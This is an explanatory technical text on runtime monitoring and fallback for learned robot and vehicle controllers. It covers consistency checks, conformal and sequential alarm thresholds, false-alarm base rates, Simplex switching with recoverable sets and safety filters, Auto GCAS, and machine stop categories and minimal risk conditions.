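*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a fast check of the controller's commands with a slow check of its progress. The fast check suits controllers that use action chunking but carry out only the first part of each chunk before planning again. If the controller plans 16 commands and carries out 8, the last 8 of one plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next, so the fast check can compare them.

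Comparing single plans would not work well, because many of these controllers choose at random among good options. Passing a van on the left and passing it on the right may both be fine. The monitor therefore draws a batch of possible plans at each planning step and computes a statistical distance $\hat{D}$ between the two batches over the moments they share. It adds these distances up over the run:

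$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat{D}(\text{plans at step } i,\ \text{plans at step } i+1).$$

Adding them up allows the monitor to catch a mild jitter that persists, as well as one violent change of plan.

A controller can also be consistently wrong, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far. The video was essential in a simulated task in which two robots closed a box. GPT-4o raised false alarms on every successful run when it received only a single image, but on only 9 percent of them when it received video.

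Agia tested the combination on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, in ten successful and ten failed runs.

| | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command consistency | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The two checks complement each other most clearly in simulated runs where the robot mainly failed to make progress. The consistency check alone caught 44 percent of those failures. Both checks together caught 93 percent, but raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percent.

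The times in the table are measured from the start of the task, so they don't show the delay that matters for braking, which is the time between things going wrong and the alarm. An alarm at any time in a failed run counted as a detection, even if it came too late to help. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this is acceptable because failures of progress do not need urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a robot that stalls beside a box, but not for the bus, which travels 112 metres in 14 seconds at 8 metres per second. The bus followed the tar smoothly, so its successive plans probably agreed, and the fast check would then have detected nothing.

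### Thresholds from successful runs

Agia set the threshold for command consistency without any examples of failure. The method, conformal prediction, turns the scores of past runs into a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as $M$ past successful runs, its final score is equally likely to have any rank among all $M+1$ scores. If the threshold is the highest past score, the new run exceeds it only by ranking first, which has probability $1/(M+1)$. If the threshold is the $k$-th highest, the probability of a false alarm is at most $k/(M+1)$.

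For the simulated tasks, Agia used 50 successful runs for calibration and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Setting the alarm threshold at the second-highest of the 50 scores limits the rate to 2/51, or 3.9 percent. The third-highest score gives 5.9 percent, which exceeds the target. The chair test had only ten calibration runs, so even the highest score guarantees no better than 1/11, about 9 percent. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration runs, and guaranteeing at most one false alarm per 10,000 runs requires at least 9,999.

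The limit applies to the whole run, even though the monitor compares its score with the threshold many times. The distances are never negative, so their running total never falls, and it exceeds the threshold during the run if and only if the final total does.

This guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with more false alarms. It does not cover missed failures, and Agia notes that covering them would require recordings of failed runs. Most importantly, it assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. Agia's box-closing test created such a shift by changing the size and proportions of the box. The controller still succeeded in 41 percent of runs, and a good monitor should not have raised an alarm during those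 successes. The monitors below all used thresholds set by the same procedure.

| What the monitor scored | Successes without an alarm, familiar boxes | Successes without an alarm, changed boxes | Failures caught, changed boxes | Average time of first alarm, changed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input, using the controller's own embedding | 98% | 0% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| Unfamiliar input, using a general image embedding | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8.2 s |
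| Smallest distance between successive plans | 97% | 27% | 100% | 12.4 s |
| Statistical distance between successive plans | 94% | 93% | 99% | 14.7 s |

The statistical distance kept almost the same false-alarm rate, although this was not guaranteed. Both embedding monitors raised an alarm on every successful run because they detected that the box was new, even though the controller could often close it. One of them also raised its alarms by far the earliest. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run will catch every failure, and can do so quickly, so detection rates and delays mean little without the false-alarm rate.

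### A test that allows stopping at any time

If a score can fall as well as rise, every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Sequential tests avoid this problem by limiting the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, no matter when the run stops.

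Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply such a test to a mathematical safety argument. A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ of the machine's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside a safe set and, on average, does not increase from one step to the next. If $B$ starts at 0.05, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 5 percent, so the machine has at least a 95 percent chance of staying in the safe set. But when a network learns $B$ from data, $B$ may increase on average for the real machine, either from the start or after conditions change.

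The test works like a series of bets against that condition. The monitor starts with a capital of $M_0 = 1$. At each step it chooses a stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ using only past data, observes the change $\delta_{t+1} = B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)$ and updates its capital:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}).$$

With a stake of 5, a rise of 0.02 in $B$ increases the capital by 10 percent, and an equal fall reduces it by 10 percent. As long as $B$ does not rise on average, the capital does not grow on average, whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. To limit this probability to 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20, which takes 32 consecutive gains of 10 percent.

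To keep the capital from becoming negative, the stake may not exceed $1/B(x_t)$. This limit makes the test slow when $B$ rises steadily, because the capital cannot grow by a larger factor than $B$ does. If $B$ starts at 0.05, the capital cannot reach 20 before $B$ reaches 1, and by then the machine may have left the safe set.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a trained controller for a robot arm. They introduced six faults, such as turning every movement command by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor stopping the arm at an alarm, that number fell to 19. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. This result used a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which loosens the limit on false alarms from 10 percent to about 27 percent. The arm left the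 workspace in 40 runs with the constant threshold and in 65 with one that starts high and falls. The monitor most often missed runs in which the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

The test needs no calibration runs, so distribution shift does not undermine it the way it undermines a conformal threshold. If $B$ still meets its condition in the new surroundings, the limit on false alarms still applies. If it does not, the test is supposed to raise an alarm. The limit applies to each run separately, so a bus that makes 20 trips a day with a 5 percent limit per trip could average one false alarm a day. Keeping the daily limit at 5 percent means allowing 0.25 percent per trip, so the capital has to reach 400 before the monitor raises an alarm.

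### Unfamiliar or dangerous

An alarm can be correct by the rules of the test and still be useless to the person who receives it. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the safety certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of the runs. These alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but the system never left the safe set.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also uses a traffic-sign detector to show that "unfamiliar" can mean several things. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the network may have seen too few pictures to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up the training. A monitor that compares new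 images with the training data will probably notice the Chinese sign, but it will treat a sign in the data as familiar even if the network never learned it. The controller then makes a confident error without the monitor raising an alarm, and the operator may learn of the fault only from outside reports.

A novelty score is a poor measure of danger because it can be high in safe situations and low in dangerous ones. For a self-driving bus, a new bus shelter can raise the score by changing the camera image, though it harms no one. A man in a reflective cape on a familiar road may barely change the score, but he may die if the bus does not brake. Estimating the danger directly would be better, as some monitors for humanoid robots do when they estimate whether the robot can still recover its balance.

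*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a machine will break a stated safety rule within a set number of steps. In its example, an autonomous plane has to keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway. The monitor has only noisy sensor readings, so it averages the risk over the possible situations, weighted by their probability. Suppose the readings imply an 80 percent chance that a van is parked, with a 1 percent risk of a violation, and a 20 percent chance that it is moving, with a 30 percent risk. The total risk is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.30$, or 6.8 percent, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. When the data leave a probability uncertain, the monitor keeps a range of values and uses those that give the highest risk. If the risk with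 a moving van could be anything from 20 to 40 percent, it uses 40 percent, and the total becomes 8.8 percent.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings, as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. The engineers must also list the possible states and transitions in advance, so the method, like a simulator, depends on their foresight. If the bus's model has no state for fresh tar, the monitor cannot calculate its risk.

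### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms if it runs often enough. A monitor that runs 50 checks a second makes 180,000 checks an hour. If the checks are independent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises 18 false alarms an hour on average. In practice, successive checks share most of their data, so false alarms tend to come in bursts and a person would notice fewer separate events. To average one false alarm per 100 hours, a monitor with independent checks would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 18 million per check.

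Requiring two alarms in a row adds only 20 milliseconds of delay, but it reduces false alarms much less than it would if the checks were independent. Independent checks would cut false alarms from 18 an hour to about one every 556 hours. In practice, a reflection or sensor glitch usually lasts longer than 20 milliseconds and causes both alarms.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the controller fails. Suppose it has one real failure per 1,000 hours, and the monitor detects 95 percent of failures and raises one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 1,000 hours, we expect 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones, so the share of real alarms is

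$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 10} \approx 9\%.$$

Detecting every failure would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, false alarms would have to become about ten times rarer. Improving the controller lowers the share. If the controller fails only once in 10,000 hours and the monitor stays the same, fewer than 1 percent of alarms are real, so the people who receive them have good reason to expect that nothing is wrong.

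This is also why test results can mislead people about how trustworthy an alarm will be. In the hardware test of RAPT, 56 of the 57 alarms were real, but the researchers had deliberately caused problems in four-fifths of the runs. If only one run in 100 had a problem, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 12 percent of alarms would be real.

### Warning operators on an alarm budget

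If people can attend to only a few alarms, a monitor has to choose when to raise them. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues built a competition around this problem that drew about 100 participants. Each entry was a program that ran a simulated electricity network, which had 36 substations according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such programs. An opponent disconnected a power line about once a day, for between two and eight hours. The run ended if any substation lost some of its supply, which the researchers treated as a blackout.

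The program could warn a human operator when it predicted that it would fail. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the blackout. It earned the most points at 35 minutes, which the researchers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. An alarm that named the wrong one of three areas lost a third of its points. A blackout without a valid alarm lost 200 points, while a run without a blackout earned 100, so keeping the network running always scored higher than correctly predicting a blackout. The alarms made up 30 percent of the total score, and the cost of running the network made up the rest.

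The two best programs each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the seven misses, the last alarm came too late, only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up gave its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then ran out of budget. The winner searched up to four steps, or 20 minutes, ahead for actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted to almost any overload and spent 10 percent of the time with too little budget for another alarm, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

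Even for the winner, most alarms were not followed by a blackout. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, or roughly 80 alarms, and five blackouts were preceded by a valid alarm. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since the program could have found a remedy after raising them. No operator took part, so the competition shows how well programs can ration their alarms, but not whether a person could have used them to prevent the blackouts.

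Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule with different controllers. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With a program that never acted, it gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in failure. With a capable program that searched for remedies by simulation, it did so in only 10. Extending the rule to simulate the loss of further lines raised these counts to 21 and 13. The capable program resolved many of the overloads that triggered the rule, so those alarms used up the alarm budget needlessly. The remaining failures had more complicated causes, which the rule often did not detect.

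## Switching automatically to a backup controller

Some failures happen too fast for a person to step in, so the response has to be automatic. An operator may have half an hour to save a power network, but only seconds to stop a car from hitting a wall. A common design for automatic responses is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It gives the machine a simpler backup controller and a rule for choosing, many times a second, which of the two controllers is in command.

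The rule only has to check whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the learned controller's next command. This is easier than what most monitors must do, because the rule does not have to determine whether the learned controller is failing. When the shuttle bus followed the fresh tar, for example, a laser scanner could still have measured the distance to the wall, and the rule could have switched control to a backup that brakes, even if the network misidentified the tar.

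Because the rule does not depend on the learned controller's inner workings, engineers have to verify only the backup and the rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex and need not be repeated when that controller changes. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller, and that if a simple controller can do the whole job, engineers should use it instead.

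### The recoverable set

A backup controller can keep the machine safe only if it takes over early enough. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this precisely. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions, and let $\beta(x)$ be the backup's command in state $x$. Leaving out disturbances, the recoverable set is the largest set $R$ for which

$$x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \beta(x)) \in R \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing.$$

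$R$ contains no unsafe states, and the machine cannot leave it while the backup is in control. At each step, the rule predicts the next state under the learned controller's command. If that state is in $R$, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, it carries out the backup's command, $\beta(x)$. Either way the next state is in $R$, so a machine that starts in $R$ stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

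If a car's backup controller brakes as hard as it can, the braking distance determines the recoverable set. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and 6 metres per second squared, it needs $900/12 = 75$ metres. If the rule runs every 0.1 seconds and the car holds its speed, the car travels 3 metres between checks. A car 77 metres from a wall could still stop, but at the next check it would be 74 metres away and could not. The rule must therefore switch to the backup at any check where the car is less than 78 metres from the wall.

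Real cars need a larger margin. If the learned controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, the distance rises to 79.5 metres, because the car would be closer and moving faster by then. If the car holds its speed but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the distance is 84 metres.

At 74 metres the car has not touched anything, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 3.5 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are within the safety limits from safe states, from which the machine can stay within them. A rule that switches to the backup controller only after the car breaks a limit will always switch too late.

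The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as the machine. A backup that can also steer around the wall may have a larger set than one that only brakes, so the learned controller can stay in command for longer. For more complicated machines, there is usually no simple formula for the set. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can compute a set in advance, but this becomes intractable for machines with many moving parts, and the result is often much smaller than the true set. Alternatively, engineers can have the system simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. This requires more computing power on board, and the prediction may be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

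### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16 fighters have carried since autumn 2014, simulates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain on a digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

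In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller that failed was a person, but the switching rule would work the same way if a neural network were flying. The rescue shows that the method can work outside a simulator, though one rescue is little evidence of how often it would fail.

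Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering, and third to preventing collisions. This order proved critical to getting the system accepted. In a study of its introduction, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Car designers face a similar choice, since switching to the backup at 100 metres instead of 78 adds a margin for error but also interrupts a learned controller that was about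 to brake on its own.

The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. If it stayed active with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the pilot has no automatic protection while such a fault lasts.

### Checking the backup's plan at run time

Auto GCAS relies on a manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. Verifying a backup in advance may be impossible if it is complicated, for example because it has to coordinate several aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks every plan the backup makes, so the backup itself doesn't need to be verified.

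Suppose the car is 80 metres from the wall at 30 metres per second, and the learned controller proposes holding that speed. The backup controller extends this command into a plan to hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake fully and remain stopped. A program called the decision module simulates the plan. In the simulation, the car stops 2 metres short of the wall, so the module stores the plan and the car carries out the first command. At the next check, the car is 77 metres away, and the learned controller again proposes holding its speed. The car would hit the wall under the new plan, so the decision module rejects it and continues with the stored one. The car brakes fully and stops 2 metres short of the wall, as the simulation predicted.

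The backup can therefore be a neural network that sometimes makes bad plans, because the decision module rejects them. If the module rejects a plan or takes too long to check it, the car follows the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only plans that are safe forever. Their proof, like the one for ordinary Simplex, works step by step, because the module only replaces one safe plan with another. A plan is safe forever if the machine can safely keep repeating its last command, as a parked car can. An airplane cannot stop in the air, so its plan might end with flying in a circle instead. Choosing a good final state is a separate problem.

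A module could keep the car safe by rejecting every new plan, but the car would then stay parked. A second theorem therefore gives three conditions under which the learned controller keeps command throughout: its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real backups and modules will probably not fully meet the last two conditions, and the learned controller will then sometimes lose command unnecessarily.

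The researchers tested the method in two case studies, one on coordinating several robots and one on groups of F-16s whose neural networks were meant to avoid collisions. When the networks alone controlled the F-16s, two of them collided. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

### Handing control back

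In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in command once it has taken over. This is simple, but the machine may never finish its task. Handing control back too soon, however, can make the brakes go on and off several times a second. Suppose the backup takes over 78 metres from the wall and brakes for 0.1 seconds. The car slows to 29.4 metres per second, and the switching distance falls to 74.97 metres. The car is now 75.03 metres from the wall, so by the same rule the learned controller could take command again. If it keeps the speed constant, it loses command at the next check, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

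Phan and colleagues set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller. Their system simulates that controller over a period ahead and returns control only if no new switch to the backup would occur in that time. A simpler version waits until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. The exact period or distance made little difference in their experiments.

The researchers also retrain the learned controller while the backup is in control. The network keeps computing commands, which the machine does not carry out, and a simulation predicts where each one would have led. Commands that would have taken the machine outside the recoverable set receive a large penalty, and the others receive a reward for performance. The researchers applied the method to a simulated rover and to a controller for an artificial pancreas.

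They also compared two ways of training a network to balance a simulated pendulum upright. In one, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command, with a penalty attached. The researchers trained networks each way with two learning algorithms, for a million steps each, and tested them from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks that had learned from the replacements made an unrecoverable command in every test, while those that had learned from penalties made none. The first group probably failed because it had never experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. It had learned only what the backup did, and the backup was no longer there during the tests.

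The retraining can correct only errors that show up in the simulation. If the bus's software mistakes the tar for the lane, the simulation will predict that following the tar is safe, and the network will earn a reward for doing so.

### Filters that alter a command

A switch replaces everything the learned controller does, even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead carries out the safe command that is closest to the one the learned controller chose. To do this it needs a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative outside them. For the car at distance $d$ from the wall, we can use

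$$h = 2ad - v^2,$$

which is positive if the car could stop before the wall and zero if it would stop exactly there. The filter allows a command $u$ only if it meets the barrier condition

$$\dot h(x,u) + \gamma\,h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Close to it, $h$ may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the car cannot cross. Hobbs and colleagues allow more general functions in place of $\gamma h$, but they must likewise increase with $h$ and equal zero at the boundary.

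Let $u$ be the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking. Since the distance shrinks at rate $v$, we have $\dot h = -2v(a+u)$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma\,(2ad - v^2)}{2v}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, a car at 30 metres per second may not accelerate once it is within 135 metres of the wall. At 100 metres it must brake at 3.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 75 metres it must brake at the full 6. If the learned controller is already braking at 4 when the car is 100 metres away, the filter changes nothing. With $\gamma = 2$, the filter requires braking only from 90 metres, but the required braking then increases much faster. A larger $\gamma$ therefore gives the learned controller more freedom but makes the correction more abrupt.

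The condition is useless if no available command satisfies it. For the car, full braking always satisfies it as long as $h$ is not negative. For a complicated machine, finding a function $h$ with this property is about as hard as finding the recoverable set, so filters do not avoid the main difficulty of Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller for cases where the filter finds no permissible command.

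Filters already run at the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can upload programs that drive small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would take the operators too long, so they filter the robots' commands to prevent collisions and otherwise change the experiments as little as possible.

### A humanoid that switches before it falls

There is no formula like the braking distance for the states from which a walking robot can recover. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, studied the Unitree G1, the same model that RAPT monitored, and described its state with 69 numbers. Their backup is a trained balancing controller that brings the robot to a standstill. To estimate the backup's recoverable set, they ran the controller in simulation from many states and trained a network to predict how close the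 robot would get to a stable stance within three seconds.

Collecting enough states near the edge of the set was difficult. The researchers trained a second program to push the simulated robot and shift its hips until it reached states that were unfamiliar but not clearly hopeless, because placing it in random postures could leave its feet inside the floor. They then ran the balancing controller from those states, added the results to the data and repeated the process. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that the network correctly identified after strong pushes rose from 67 to 89 percent. The monitor switches to the balancing controller if the predicted outcome is too poor or the state too unfamiliar, and the robot can resume walking once it is standing still.

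Feng and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation, with 4,096 runs for each level of pushing. They used a healthy walking controller and one they had degraded with heavy sensor noise and blackouts. The last column below is the share of runs with a switch divided by the reduction in falls.

| | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a switch | Runs with a switch per fall avoided |
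|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no pushes | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Healthy, hardest pushes | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 6.2 |
| Degraded, no pushes | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% | 3.8 |
| Degraded, hardest pushes | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% | 3.5 |

Without pushes, the monitor prevented about 70 percent of the degraded controller's falls, but it interrupted almost every run. In at least 58 percent of the runs it interrupted, the robot would have stayed on its feet without the switch. Some of those switches may have been sensible precautions, but the robot stopped walking each time, and a delivery robot that stops on nearly every trip is hardly useful. The interruptions are easier to accept during development, which the degraded controller was meant to represent, because a few seconds of standing still are better than a broken robot.

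When the healthy controller ran without pushes, the monitor never interrupted it, whereas a monitor trained by an older method switched in more than 86 percent of harmless cases. Under the hardest pushes, the new monitor predicted every fall in advance, but 44 percent of the runs with a switch still ended in a fall. The weak point was therefore the balancing controller, which could not always save the robot even after a warning. On average, the torso hit the ground 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure. Recovery was already unlikely at the time of the prediction, so the robot could use those 0.58 seconds mainly to soften the fall.

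These figures come from simulations with deliberately large random variations, and Feng and colleagues expect fewer falls on a real robot. They demonstrated the monitor on the real G1 but did not measure failure rates there. They also acknowledge that the network's predictions are uncalibrated, so a predicted 10 percent risk may not mean one failure in ten. A learned recoverable set therefore lacks the guarantee that the braking formula gives the car.

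### When the guarantee fails

The proof that a Simplex system stays safe assumes that the rule uses the machine's true state. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, observes that published guarantees generally assume that the estimate of this state has either no error or random error of a known size. If the car's sensors overstate the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the rule switches at 73 metres instead of 78, and the car hits the wall at 4.9 metres per second.

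Errors in the model of the machine can be worse. If the brakes are 10 percent weaker than the model assumes, a car that switches at 78 metres hits the wall at 27 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared of braking, it hits the wall at 60 km/h. Black-Box Simplex has the same weakness, because its decision module would check the plan against the wrong braking figure and approve it. Mehmood and colleagues correctly reply that conventional control theory needs an accurate model too, but distribution shift often consists of this kind of change in how the machine responds.

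Engineers can allow for such errors by checking every state the machine might reach within stated limits, instead of one predicted path. If they always assume a wet road, the car has to switch to the backup controller at 115.5 metres. It will then stop in time on either surface, but on dry roads the backup takes over 37.5 metres earlier than necessary. The allowance fails if the road is icy and the limits did not include ice.

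The backup can also avoid one danger by entering another. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate backups for avoiding the ground and for staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once, a system that deals with the more urgent one first may avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. A switching rule also protects only against states that its designers have declared unsafe, so it would have helped Waymo's car in the San Antonio flood only if they had included flood water.

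A fault in shared perception is particularly dangerous because it can disable the learned controller, the rule and the backup together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks for language, images and actions. In the paper's design, neural networks turn sensor data into an explicit description of the surroundings, which planning and run-time monitoring share. The paper acknowledges that sensor noise and distribution shift carry over into this description. If the description leaves out the man in the reflective rain cape, the rule is applied to an apparently empty road and does not trigger the brakes.

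Zheng and colleagues want perception programs to report "unknown" when their confidence is low, so the rest of the system can react. This would not help when a program makes an error with high confidence, such as mistaking fresh tar for the lane. Giving the switching rule and the backup controller a separate laser scanner would help more, because it measures distance directly and does not depend on how dark the road looks.

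Faults that affect both the learned controller and its backup can cause most of the uncontained failures, even if such faults are rare. Suppose a learned controller has one catastrophic failure per 100,000 hours and the backup contains 98 percent of them, leaving one uncontained failure per five million hours. If a tenth of the failures instead come from a perception fault that also blinds the backup, that fault alone causes one uncontained failure per million hours. With the backup still containing 98 percent of the other failures, the total rate of uncontained failures is about six times as high as before.

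## Choosing a safe state to fall back to

Switching off a learned controller does not make the machine safe. If the shuttle bus's software shuts down at 8 metres per second, the bus rolls on with nobody steering, and a backup controller still has to bring it to rest in a place where it can wait. The backup controller therefore needs a final state to aim for, and Black-Box Simplex leaves that choice to the engineers. Almost any stationary position will do on an empty campus road, but a bus stopped on a motorway is an obstacle, and a drone 30 metres up cannot simply stop.

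### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies its three categories to robot arms:

- a category 0 stop removes the power immediately;
- a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power;
- a category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

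A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, because it needs no sensors or controller. But nothing controls the motion while the machine slows down. The glossary of one robot manual, ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, warns that an arm may leave its programmed path in such a stop, since each joint may brake as fast as it can. If the arm is reaching between two posts and the elbow stops before the shoulder, the hand can swing into one of them. Machines with heavy moving parts may also coast for some time, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells users to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped.

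In a category 1 stop, the controller brakes the same arm along its path, and the power goes off once the arm is still or after one second, whichever comes first. The time limit is there in case the controller does not brake, but a hand moving at 1 metre per second could still travel a metre before the power goes off.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors ready to move again, so a faulty controller could restart them. According to *Stop Category*, in the supplier wenglor's glossary, engineers may use this stop only to change a machine's operating mode, not to shut the machine down in an emergency. This rule makes sense for an arm whose brakes hold it in place without power.

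The order of preference is different for a multicopter, a drone held up by several rotors. The best choice is usually the equivalent of a category 1 stop, which is to land and then switch off the motors. A category 0 stop at 30 metres cuts the power, and the drone falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 87 km/h. Hovering, the equivalent of a category 2 stop, lasts only as long as the battery and needs a working controller throughout.

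Landing requires some sensing. Suppose a drone 30 metres up can still measure its height but not its position, and the wind carries it sideways at 2 metres per second. If it descends at 1 metre per second, it lands 60 metres downwind. At 3 metres per second it lands only 20 metres downwind, although it has to slow down for the last few metres. Cutting the power in mid-air makes sense only if continuing to fly is more dangerous than falling, for example if the drone is heading for a crowd and the ground below it is empty.

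### Robots that fall without power

Like a drone, a walking robot may fall if its power is cut, because its legs can give way. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres up can reach the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If a worker presses the emergency stop because a humanoid is too close, it may fall on them.

Standing still does not solve this, because a two-legged robot stays upright only while a controller keeps correcting its balance. The balancing controller that Feng and colleagues used as a backup for the Unitree G1 effectively performs a category 2 stop, which the supplier's glossary rules out in an emergency. In a category 1 stop, the robot would kneel or sit down before the power goes off. That is a safer final state, but to reach it the robot needs time and free floor space, and it must still be able to balance.

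ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, national standards bodies were reviewing a committee draft, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

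According to the proposal for the new standard, which the British trade association MTA links to, the existing standards are not enough. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial workplaces. The new standard will apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls.

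### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. The cause may be a breakdown, a failure of the automated system, a departure from the operational design domain, or a person who does not respond to a request to take over.

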